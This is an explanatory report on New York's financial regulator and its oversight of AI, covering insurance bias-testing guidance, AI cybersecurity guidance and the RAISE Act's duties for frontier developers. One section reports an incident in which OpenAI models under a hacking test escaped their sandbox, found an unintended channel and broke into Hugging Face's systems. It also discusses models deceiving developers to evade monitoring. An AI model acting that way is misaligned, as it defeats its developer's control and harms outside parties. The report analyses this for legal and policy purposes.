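# The New York State Department of Financial Services and its role in AI oversight

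## What is the Department of Financial Services, and how did it come to oversee AI developers?

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in New York. From January 1, 2027, it will also oversee the companies that develop the most capable AI models, whether or not they have anything to do with finance, under a state law called the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill that the legislature first passed gave DFS no role.

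The department grew out of a Banking Department dating from 1851 and an Insurance Department dating from 1859, according to testimony by its current head, Kaitlin Asrow, to the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (2026). The state merged the two into DFS on October 3, 2011. DFS now supervises more than 3,100 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets, the news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). In March 2025 it had 1,359 staff and a budget of $345 million, according to Insurance Journal, and it supervised more than 1,900 insurance companies and 15 of the banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. The firms DFS supervises pay most of its costs through yearly assessments.

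The department is run by a superintendent, whom the governor nominates and the state Senate votes on. The Senate confirmed Adrienne Harris to the post (Insurance Journal, *Harris Confirmed as New York Financial Services Chief*, 2022). When Harris left, Governor Kathy Hochul appointed Asrow acting superintendent from October 18, 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Asrow was still acting superintendent on November 25, 2026.

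### The department's tools

DFS's strongest power is licensing, because a firm that needs a licence and lacks one may not do the business. Its next strongest is regulation, which lets it write binding rules under powers the legislature has given it. The two often come together. Asrow told legislators, for example, that New York enacted a licensing regime for "buy now, pay later" loans in 2025, and that in February 2026 DFS proposed regulations for them covering interest rates, late fees, disclosures and dispute handling.

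DFS conducts examinations of licensed firms, reviewing their records and controls. If it finds a breach, it can seek a penalty, and such cases usually end in a settlement. DFS says it collected $575 million in penalties over the five years to October 2026. Guidance has the least force, since it explains how DFS reads existing law and is not itself a law or regulation. DFS issues guidance in circular letters, which go to insurers, and industry letters, which go to other supervised firms as well. The department's 2024 letters on AI are guidance.

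Cybersecurity illustrates the difference. DFS's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires firms to assess their own cyber risks. Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company, agreed to pay $4.75 million for failings that included going almost four years without completing a comprehensive assessment, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026). In September 2026, DFS issued guidance that named the launch of powerful new AI models as the kind of market development that can make it necessary to update a risk assessment, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. A bank does not break any rule by ignoring this advice. To penalise the bank, DFS would have to show that its assessment fell short of Part 500 itself. The advice still matters in practice because it tells firms what an examiner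 is likely to ask.

### Part 500 and the virtual-currency licence

Part 500 (23 NYCRR Part 500) is the department's best-known technology rule. It took effect in 2017, and DFS amended it in November 2023, phasing in the new requirements over two years. It applies to "covered entities", the firms and people that operate under a New York banking, insurance or financial services licence. Among other things, they must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password), securely dispose of customer data they no longer need, and notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred.

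DFS enforces its reporting rule, as its case against Mr. Cooper and its new owner, Rocket Mortgage, shows. Rocket Mortgage missed the 72-hour deadline seven times, in some cases by more than a year, Insurance Journal reported, and paid $2 million for this and other violations. At Mr. Cooper, attackers phoned the IT help desk, pretended to be employees, and talked the staff into giving them temporary passwords. They then stole large amounts of private customer information. Mr. Cooper reported the attack in November 2023, and the penalty came three years later, in November 2026. Rocket Mortgage's late reports and the long wait for a penalty against Mr. Cooper are relevant to the RAISE Act, which also relies on companies to report their own incidents within 72 hours.

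Virtual currency is DFS's closest precedent for taking on a new industry. DFS was the first US regulator to license virtual-currency companies, under a 2015 regulation that created a special licence, the "BitLicense". Asrow ran this work from 2022 until she became acting superintendent. She told legislators that in that time DFS tripled the headcount of its virtual-currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. Assessing her own programme, she also said that New York's regime "is regarded as the strongest in the world".

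DFS introduced its virtual-currency licence in 2015, and seven years later its virtual-currency team was still small enough for a new head to triple it. A regulator can evidently write rules for an unfamiliar industry well before it has the people to supervise it thoroughly. The precedent is also imperfect because virtual-currency firms hold and move customers' money, which DFS has always supervised, whereas a company training an AI model may never handle New Yorkers' savings.

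### How the RAISE Act reached DFS

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* concerns "frontier models", the largest general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The act first defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would need about three years to do that many.

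State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the original bill, and both houses passed it on June 12, 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required developers to send their safety protocols and incident reports to the state Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which handles disasters and security threats. WRVO (2025), a public radio station, reported the same two recipients in June. The Attorney General could have sued over violations, but the bill gave no agency the job of writing further rules or supervising developers from day to day.

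The bill reached Hochul only in December. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". When New York governors support only part of a bill, they can sign it on the understanding that the legislature will promptly pass a second law, called a chapter amendment, changing the first. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite, taken almost word for word from SB 53, a California law weaker than the New York bill. Talks seemed to stall, and then the legislators won back several provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which California gives developers 15 days to file. Gounardes also pointed to the new oversight office, which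 he said had broader authority than anything in California's law.

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that agreed amendments would pass, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill was introduced on January 6, 2026, and passed the second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed the original text in full and replaced it.

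| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amendment signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers, with more duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in DFS |
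| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can write further rules | Nobody | New office in DFS |
| Maximum civil penalty in a suit by the Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |

The legislature therefore gave up a good deal of substance in exchange for a regulator. How good that trade was depends on how the office uses its rulemaking power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California gave its own agency no comparable power. The office reports to the superintendent of DFS. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time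 hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### Why DFS?

California's equivalent body is its Office of Emergency Services (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*), and the June bill had named New York's emergency-services agency, so a financial regulator was not the obvious choice for the office. Since Hochul's first offer was nearly a copy of the California law, the DFS office probably emerged during the December negotiations. Route Fifty's account does not make clear who suggested DFS.

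Officials have given brief reasons for the arrangement. *What rules has New York placed on AI?*, published by FingerLakes1.com, reports that unnamed state officials said it builds on the department's experience regulating complex, high-risk industries. It also paraphrases a statement Asrow made as acting superintendent that DFS had already helped shape responsible AI use in financial services and was ready to expand that work.

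Hochul's signing memo promised a new office to receive incident reports and "help facilitate transparency and safety", but did not name DFS. Her press release did name the department, in a passage quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, and described the office's purpose as ensuring "AI frontier model transparency". The sponsors argued for having a dedicated office. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they listed it among the protections that went beyond California's and stressed that fees on developers would fund it. That argument supports a regulator with its own income, but it would apply equally well to an office elsewhere in the state government.

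The officials' argument from experience is reasonable but limited. DFS already registers companies, takes in confidential incident reports, writes technical rules and bills an industry for the cost of supervising it, all of which the new office must do. Asrow's point about AI is weaker. The three pieces of AI guidance she says she developed in 2024 concern how financial firms use AI in insurance pricing, customer service at virtual-currency companies and cybersecurity. Frontier developers' reports will cover other matters, such as whether a model could give expert help to someone building a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Little in the department's record prepares it to judge these risks. Alston & Bird, a law firm, calls the change a significant expansion of the department's authority, because that authority now reaches large AI developers outside financial services.

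The 72-hour deadline was already in the June 2025 bill, which would have sent the reports elsewhere, so it cannot have come with the move to DFS. Part 500 has the same deadline, but that doesn't add to the case for DFS.

Outside lawyers and commentators have offered their own ideas, separate from the state's reasons, about what DFS brings to the job. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and suggests that it may seek a similar lead in AI. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that states could securely share confidential AI safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. If so, that is a practical advantage of choosing a financial regulator, but Narayan made the argument six months after Hochul signed the amendment, and no official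 is on record as having had it in mind.

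## What has the department told insurers and banks to do about AI?

DFS gave its main instructions on AI in two 2024 letters, which are guidance rather than binding rules. In July it told insurers how to check that AI and outside data do not lead them to discriminate when they decide whom to insure and at what price. In October it told every firm bound by Part 500, its cybersecurity regulation, how to handle cyber risks from AI.

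### What the insurance letter covers

Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which DFS adopted on July 11, 2024, covers pricing and underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms). It applies to every insurer authorised to write insurance in New York, as well as non-profit health insurers, health maintenance organisations, fraternal benefit societies and the state's insurance fund. Gaul and Potesky's *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (2024) lists Child Health Plus, the Essential Plan and Medicaid managed care as public health programmes that DFS left out. Business insurance has no blanket exemption. According to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), DFS told insurers that business cover can affect consumers directly because sole proprietors buy it.

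The letter covers external consumer data, meaning information that supplements or replaces the traditional facts an insurer looks at, or that indicates an applicant's lifestyle. DFS excluded some familiar sources, including motor vehicle reports, prescription drug data and criminal history searches. The letter also covers AI systems, whether or not they use external consumer data, so a model that priced car insurance from driving records alone would probably still be covered.

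The main law behind the letter is Article 26 of New York's Insurance Law. It protects people from discrimination based on race, colour, creed, national origin, disability, sex, marital status and other grounds, such as being a victim of domestic abuse or a living organ donor. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Insurers in the Crosshairs, Part II*, DFS declined to define "unfair" or "unlawful" discrimination further because state and federal laws already define them.

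### The three-step test

DFS expects an insurer to test an AI system before putting it into use, at regular intervals afterwards, and whenever the system or its data change materially. Gaul and Potesky, one of whom used to be a deputy superintendent at the state's Insurance Department, single out the test before use as unusual, because other regulators had simply prohibited discriminatory outcomes. The test has three steps:

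1. The insurer checks whether the data or the model produces disproportionate adverse effects for a protected class, or for people in similar circumstances. If there is no prima facie sign of this (no gap that on its face calls for an explanation), the test ends.
2. If there is such a sign, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the gap. If it finds none, it must change the model or the data and go back to step 1.
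3. If it has a good reason, it searches for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still reasonably meet its business needs, and keeps a record of the search. If it finds one, it must switch and go back to step 1. If it finds none, it may carry on, but it must manage the model's risks and repeat the search at least once a year.

Suppose an insurer's model offers the standard rate to 60% of applicants in group A and 80% in group B, and quotes the rest a higher price or refuses them. Dividing 60 by 80 gives a ratio of 0.75. This ratio is the first of six measures that DFS gave as examples in the letter, and DFS encouraged insurers to use more than one.

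| Measure | What the insurer works out | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | One group's rate of good outcomes divided by the other's | 0.75 |
| Denials odds ratio | One group's odds of a bad outcome divided by the other's | 2.7 (odds of 40 to 60, against 20 to 80) |
| Standardised mean difference | The gap between average outcomes, scaled by how much outcomes vary | About 0.45 |
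| Z-tests and t-tests | Whether the gap could easily be chance | With 20 applicants in each group, it could; with 1,000 in each, it could not |
| Marginal effects | How much a small change in one variable alters the chance of a bad outcome | Depends on the model |
| Drivers of disparity | Which variables cause the gap | Depends on the model |

The letter sets no passing threshold for any of these. US employment law has long had a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and 0.75 would fall short of it. DFS instead left it "up to insurers to determine the appropriate sufficiency thresholds and standards of proof", in a passage that Debevoise quotes. An insurer could in principle decide that only ratios below 0.7 need explaining, and stop at step 1. It would have to document its reasoning and show the record to DFS on request. An examiner could object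 that the threshold was too lenient, but could not cite a number in the letter.

A careful insurer would go on to step 2 with a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose it traces the gap to a variable for how often an applicant has moved house. It must then show that people who move often make more claims, and that it has a fair and lawful reason to charge them for it. If it can, it goes on to step 3. Suppose it then finds that an applicant's record of past claims predicts new ones nearly as well, and that using this instead raises group A's share to 72% while group B's stays at 80%. The ratio is now 0.9, and the insurer should switch and start the test again. If no alternative works, it may keep the original model and its ratio of 0.75. The letter therefore allows a large gap if the insurer can justify it and can find no better method.

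DFS's approach avoids holding all insurers to a single threshold, which might suit life insurance but make no sense for car insurance. The approach also makes the test harder to enforce. Colorado, which passed the first US law on the subject in 2021, took the opposite approach. Gaul and Potesky describe its insurance regulator as still "grappling" in 2024 with which statistical measures to prescribe.

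### How can an insurer test for race without asking about it?

Insurers need to know who belongs to which group to calculate any of these ratios, but they often do not have this information. In 1964, New York's insurance regulator banned questions about race, colour, creed and national origin from the industry's forms. In comments on the draft letter, insurers argued that they could not run tests on data they did not collect.

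Epstein Becker Green reports that DFS rejected the argument but limited the testing duty to classes that an insurer's existing data reveal or that the insurer can reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* adds that insurers may infer a person's protected status for this limited purpose but may not base a price on it. DFS mentioned one method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, without endorsing it. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

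Insurers can infer little about most other protected characteristics from names and addresses. Debevoise concludes that the testing will in practice cover only race and perhaps sex. If so, a model could put disabled people or victims of domestic abuse at a disadvantage and still pass step 1, unless the insurer already held data on them. This is probably the largest gap in the test, and DFS could not easily close it without asking insurers to collect very sensitive information.

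### Boards, vendors and notices to consumers

The insurer's board is responsible for the overall outcome of using AI, and senior managers are responsible for running it day to day. The board, or managers acting for it, should approve written policies at least once a year. DFS also expects the insurer to keep an inventory of every AI system that it uses, is developing or has recently retired, along with records of tests and consumer complaints. DFS can request these records in an examination or demand a special report.

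Many insurers buy their models and data from vendors. An insurer remains responsible for what it buys, and may not simply accept a vendor's assurance that a product does not discriminate. Its contracts should, "where appropriate and available", give it the right to audit the vendor or receive an auditor's report, and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. That qualifier allows for a small insurer that cannot persuade a large vendor to accept such terms.

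An insurer should tell consumers whether it uses AI, whether it uses data from outside vendors, and how to ask which data led to its decision. If it refuses coverage or charges more, it must also give specific reasons and the source of its information. It cannot withhold these on the grounds that a vendor's algorithm is secret. Failing to explain may count as an unfair trade practice under another part of the Insurance Law.

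Lawyers disagree about when the notice is due. Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) puts it before the insurer uses AI at all. Gaul and Potesky tie it to an adverse decision, as does Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). Under the second reading, a customer who is accepted at the normal price might never learn that the insurer used AI.

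### What changed after insurers commented on the draft

DFS had published a draft on January 17, 2024. Insurers, trade associations, advisory firms and universities commented on it, and Gaul and Potesky call the resulting changes minimal. Apart from the limit on data collection, the main concession was on proxies, variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race. Under the draft, an insurer would have had to show that its external data did not act as a proxy in a discriminatory way. According to Mayer Brown, the final letter instead requires the insurer to evaluate how far the data correlate with a protected class and, if there is a correlation, to consider whether it has a legitimate business need to use them.

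Some readers could take the letter's new wording to mean that any variable correlated with a protected class is a proxy for it. Debevoise reads it more narrowly, as covering only variables whose predictive power comes largely from that correlation. Home ownership, for example, might correlate with race but predict claims equally well within each racial group, so it would not be a proxy under the narrower reading. An insurer can tell these two kinds of variable apart by controlling for race in its tests, but only if its estimates of race are good enough.

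Other changes made the letter stricter. DFS extended it to health maintenance organisations and non-profit health insurers, clarified that it covers AI systems that use no external data, and added the yearly search for alternatives and the vendor contract terms. It also gave insurers 15 days to tell applicants why they do not qualify for accelerated underwriting, in which an insurer uses data to reach a quick decision. DFS refused to relax the duties of boards or the oversight of vendors, saying both matched its long-standing approach to supervision.

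### The 2024 letter on AI and cybersecurity

DFS sent its industry letter of October 16, 2024 to banks and other licensed firms as well as insurers. According to Skeath, McMurrough and Lauber (2025), in *NYDFS issues guidance on AI cybersecurity risks*, DFS stated that the letter "does not impose any new requirements". DFS argued that Part 500 already requires firms to assess the cyber threats relevant to their business, and that these now include AI.

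DFS described four risks, two from criminals' use of AI and two from firms' own use of it. It recommended combining several controls, so none of them belongs to one risk alone, but the closest matches are these:

| Risk | How it arises | Part 500 controls, as DFS would apply them to AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled social engineering | Criminals use fake voices, video or messages to trick staff into revealing passwords or sending money | Login checks that deepfakes cannot defeat; training on how to verify urgent payment requests |
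| AI-enhanced cyberattacks | Attackers find and exploit software weaknesses faster, and less skilled criminals can launch attacks | Risk assessments that take account of attackers' AI; monitoring for new weaknesses; response plans that cover AI |
| Exposure or theft of private data | AI tools often need large stores of personal data, which attract thieves | Deleting data the firm no longer needs; keeping an inventory of the rest; limiting who has access |
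| Dependence on vendors | A weakness at a supplier of AI or data spreads to the firm | Checks on suppliers; a duty on them to report AI-related incidents; contractual promises to protect data |

DFS's most specific advice is about logins. Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication, but some second factors are easier to fake than others. DFS advised firms to avoid checks by text message, voice or video, and to use digital certificates or physical security keys instead. A security key uses cryptography to prove that the person logging in holds a particular device, so an attacker can't get past it with a cloned voice. For fingerprints and other biometric checks, DFS suggested technology that can tell whether the print or image comes from a live person.

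Better logins would not stop every attack of this kind. Attackers tricked a help desk at Mr. Cooper, and a convincing imitation of an employee's voice would make this easier. Staff training and a second way of confirming who is calling therefore matter as much as the login technology.

Skeath and colleagues report that DFS also suggested that firms monitor their own AI tools for unusual queries, which could be attempts to extract private data, and stop staff from entering such data into public AI systems. DFS recommended that firms using AI start keeping data inventories immediately, before the amended Part 500 required them to. It also noted that firms could gain substantially by building AI into their own defences.

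### What DFS has added since

DFS has followed up its 2024 cybersecurity letter several times. In October 2025 it issued guidance on technology vendors that named AI among the services firms buy. On May 21, 2026 it published two letters about a "heightened threat environment", one of them on the most advanced AI models. The law firm Orrick (2026) quotes DFS's warning that these models "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding weaknesses in computer systems. DFS urged firms to update their risk assessments and consider replacing outdated systems before such models became more widely available. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this guidance was narrower than the 2024 letter, which also covered deepfakes and data.

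The September 2026 guidance on AI launches and risk assessments seems to be the document DFS issued on September 10. MLex's *New York DFS issues new cybersecurity guidance on risk assessments* (2026) describes the September 10 document as setting out how broad assessments should be, how often firms should do them and how they should shape a firm's defences. Part 500 already requires firms to update their assessments every year. A bank that followed the advice on AI might have to update them more often, since developers now release major models several times a year. DFS also wants firms to identify where several critical functions depend on a single provider, as Pape reported in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (2026). Its earlier vendor guidance did not cover this kind of dependence, which matters for AI if many of a bank's tools run on the same company's model.

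The department's latest step concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases on a person's behalf. At the start of December 2026, DFS asked financial firms, AI developers and others how consumers are using agents, what controls apply to the agents' actions and what cyber risks they pose. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the answers will inform future policy. DFS has so far set no expectations specific to agents.

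### Is DFS enforcing the letters?

There is little public evidence that DFS is enforcing its AI guidance. The insurance letter had no effective date, and Alston & Bird reported in August 2024 that DFS staff would not give a deadline for compliance or say when examinations would begin. None of the law firms' accounts of the letter names an insurer that DFS has examined or penalised over it, but most were written within weeks of its adoption, when there had hardly been time for a case.

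The evidence on cybersecurity is slightly better. DFS based its October 2025 vendor guidance partly on gaps it had found in recent reviews of firms, according to Mondaq's *NY Department of Financial Services Signals Increased Scrutiny of Third-Party Technology*. Those reviews show that DFS was checking how firms managed their vendors, one of the four subjects of the 2024 letter, though it is unclear whether they looked at AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig predicts in *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* that examiners will use the May 2026 letters too.

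The known penalties were for violations of Part 500 itself and followed older attacks. Order Express, a money services business, agreed to pay $250,000 over violations that came to light after a 2022 ransomware attack, according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*. Nothing in the published summary of the case concerns AI. The penalty came about four years after the attack, and Mr. Cooper's came three years after the attack on that company. At that pace, a firm that suffered a deepfake attack just after the October 2024 letter would not face a penalty until late 2027 or 2028, so the absence of a case so far is weak evidence of how strictly DFS will apply its advice.

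## What powers does the RAISE Act give the department over AI developers?

The RAISE Act lets DFS register the largest AI developers, charge them for the cost of oversight, collect confidential reports about dangerous incidents and write further reporting rules. These powers belong to the new office, which DFS has named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not let DFS stop a company from releasing a model that the department considers unsafe, and only the state Attorney General can seek the larger penalties.

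Many accounts written before the March 2026 amendment are out of date. In early January 2026, for example, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported it was unclear whether the amendment would keep a yearly independent audit of each developer. The final text does not require one.

### Which developers the act covers

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as any person or organisation outside government that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The act therefore applies to a company as soon as it starts training its first frontier model, but not to a bank that runs its customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

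Revenue from any business counts toward the $500 million threshold for "large" developers, including the revenue of affiliates (parents, subsidiaries and sister companies). A small AI lab owned by a big retailer would therefore count as large, while an independent lab earning $400 million would not. Revenue in 2026 determines a developer's status in 2027.

The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to the text published by the New York State Legislature. A model that New Yorkers can use online presumably operates partly in the state, so most developers based elsewhere are probably covered too. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium.

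### What developers must do

Large developers have every duty that smaller ones have, and several more:

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| On releasing a new model | Publish a transparency report with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part outside evaluators played |
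| Safety framework | No duty | Write one, publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it | Make none about whether they follow their framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to DIGIT within 72 hours | No further duty |
| Models in internal use | No duty | Send DIGIT summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months |
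| Registration | No duty | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs |

Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a significant risk, of a kind that can be foreseen, that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

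The framework is the developer's own account of how it handles these risks. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten subjects the framework must describe in detail, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The act lets the developer set its own danger thresholds. Because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The requirement to describe each subject "in detail" only partly offsets this incentive to be vague.

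Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites and do not have to send them to DIGIT. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify what they removed. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the act does not expressly entitle DIGIT to see it.

### Registration and fees

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, under section 1428 (the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026)). The statement must give:

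- the developer's name and every name it trades under;
- the address of its main place of business and of each New York office;
- its significant owners;
- three named contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries.

Which owners a developer must list depends on whether it or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. If neither is, the developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more or has done so in the past five years. If either is, it must list only owners of 50% or more, and often there will be none. The state will therefore learn much less about a developer's owners once it goes public.

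Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. DIGIT sets the statement's form and can ask for more information than the act lists.

DFS also charges large developers for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. It divides the costs among them in "pro rata shares", but section 1428 does not define the basis for these shares. If the costs were $5 million and there were ten large developers, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If DFS based the shares on revenue instead, a developer with 40% of the group's combined revenue would pay $2 million. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although DIGIT must also review their incident reports.

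DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have registered, leaving out their contacts' details.

### Incident reports and internal-use summaries

Under section 1422, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. It must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

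The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If the developer later learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents, though DIGIT does not have to review these reports. This option could matter to employees who think their company is hiding something, but Davis Polk notes that the final act has no whistleblower protections, so they would have to rely on other laws for protection.

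The internal-use summaries give DIGIT its only regular information about models that a company has not released. The duty to submit them covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk but sets no minimum standard for the assessment itself. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that duties of this type encourage companies to assess less, or less rigorously. The framework offers some protection, because it must explain how the developer assesses risks from internal use, and the developer must follow it.

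Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's public records law, and remain exempt if DIGIT passes them to another government body. DIGIT may share them and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The act does not exempt disclosure statements, so a journalist could request a developer's list of owners, although DFS might withhold some of it under the records law's general exceptions.

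From January 1, 2028, DIGIT must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders on the incidents it has reviewed, and recommend any changes to the act. It must combine and anonymise the incident information. If developers report only one or two incidents in a year, DIGIT may be able to disclose little about them while keeping them anonymous.

### Would the Hugging Face incident have been reportable?

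In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The RAISE Act was not in force, but the incident shows how its definition would work. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

| What the act makes reportable | Does the July incident fit? |
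|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | No, because the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

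The incident could have been reportable only as deception, and only if it met every part of that definition. The models certainly got round OpenAI's controls. Narayan writes that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate. It is less clear whether they deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena write that the models may just have used every means available to solve the task, and that public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

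Sources also disagree about the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law, which has the same definition, expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack a target inside a closed environment.

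The hardest requirement to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". One reason to report is that the models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. But Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and that most improvements in AI capabilities raise the potential for harm. They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report, which seems right, although a cautious developer might well have filed one.

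The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have made the incident reportable. According to National Law Review, that bill covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The final act made far fewer events reportable.

OpenAI might still have had to mention the incident in a quarterly summary, if it had assessed what the escape meant for the risks of using its models internally. DIGIT could have received that summary up to three months later.

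### Can DIGIT close the gap by rule?

Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the act. DIGIT also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information after a critical safety incident or sending frameworks to the office (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026).

DIGIT cannot rewrite the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it could probably get much the same result by creating a separate reporting duty. That duty could cover, for instance, any case in which a model escapes a test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt. The statute gives DIGIT broad authority to make rules in the sentence before the one that lets it "consider" requirements, so a developer would have a weak argument that DIGIT can consider a requirement but not impose it. DIGIT could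 also require a fuller account after each incident. Arnold and Llerena list what it might contain, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

Rules would take time, because DIGIT must first publish a proposal and invite comments, and they could cover only reporting and publication. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further, by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing and to have stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that such protections might also be needed. In New York, DIGIT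 could probably require developers to report the results of their monitoring, but a duty to monitor would be harder to fit under section 1429.

DIGIT can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this option would have to tell DIGIT and send it a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. Violating the federal standard would then also violate New York's law. The option covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to register and publish their frameworks. Davis Polk found no federal standard that New York could accept.

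### Who can penalise what

DIGIT and the Attorney General share enforcement:

| Breach | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer does not file a disclosure statement, or leaves false information in it uncorrected | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
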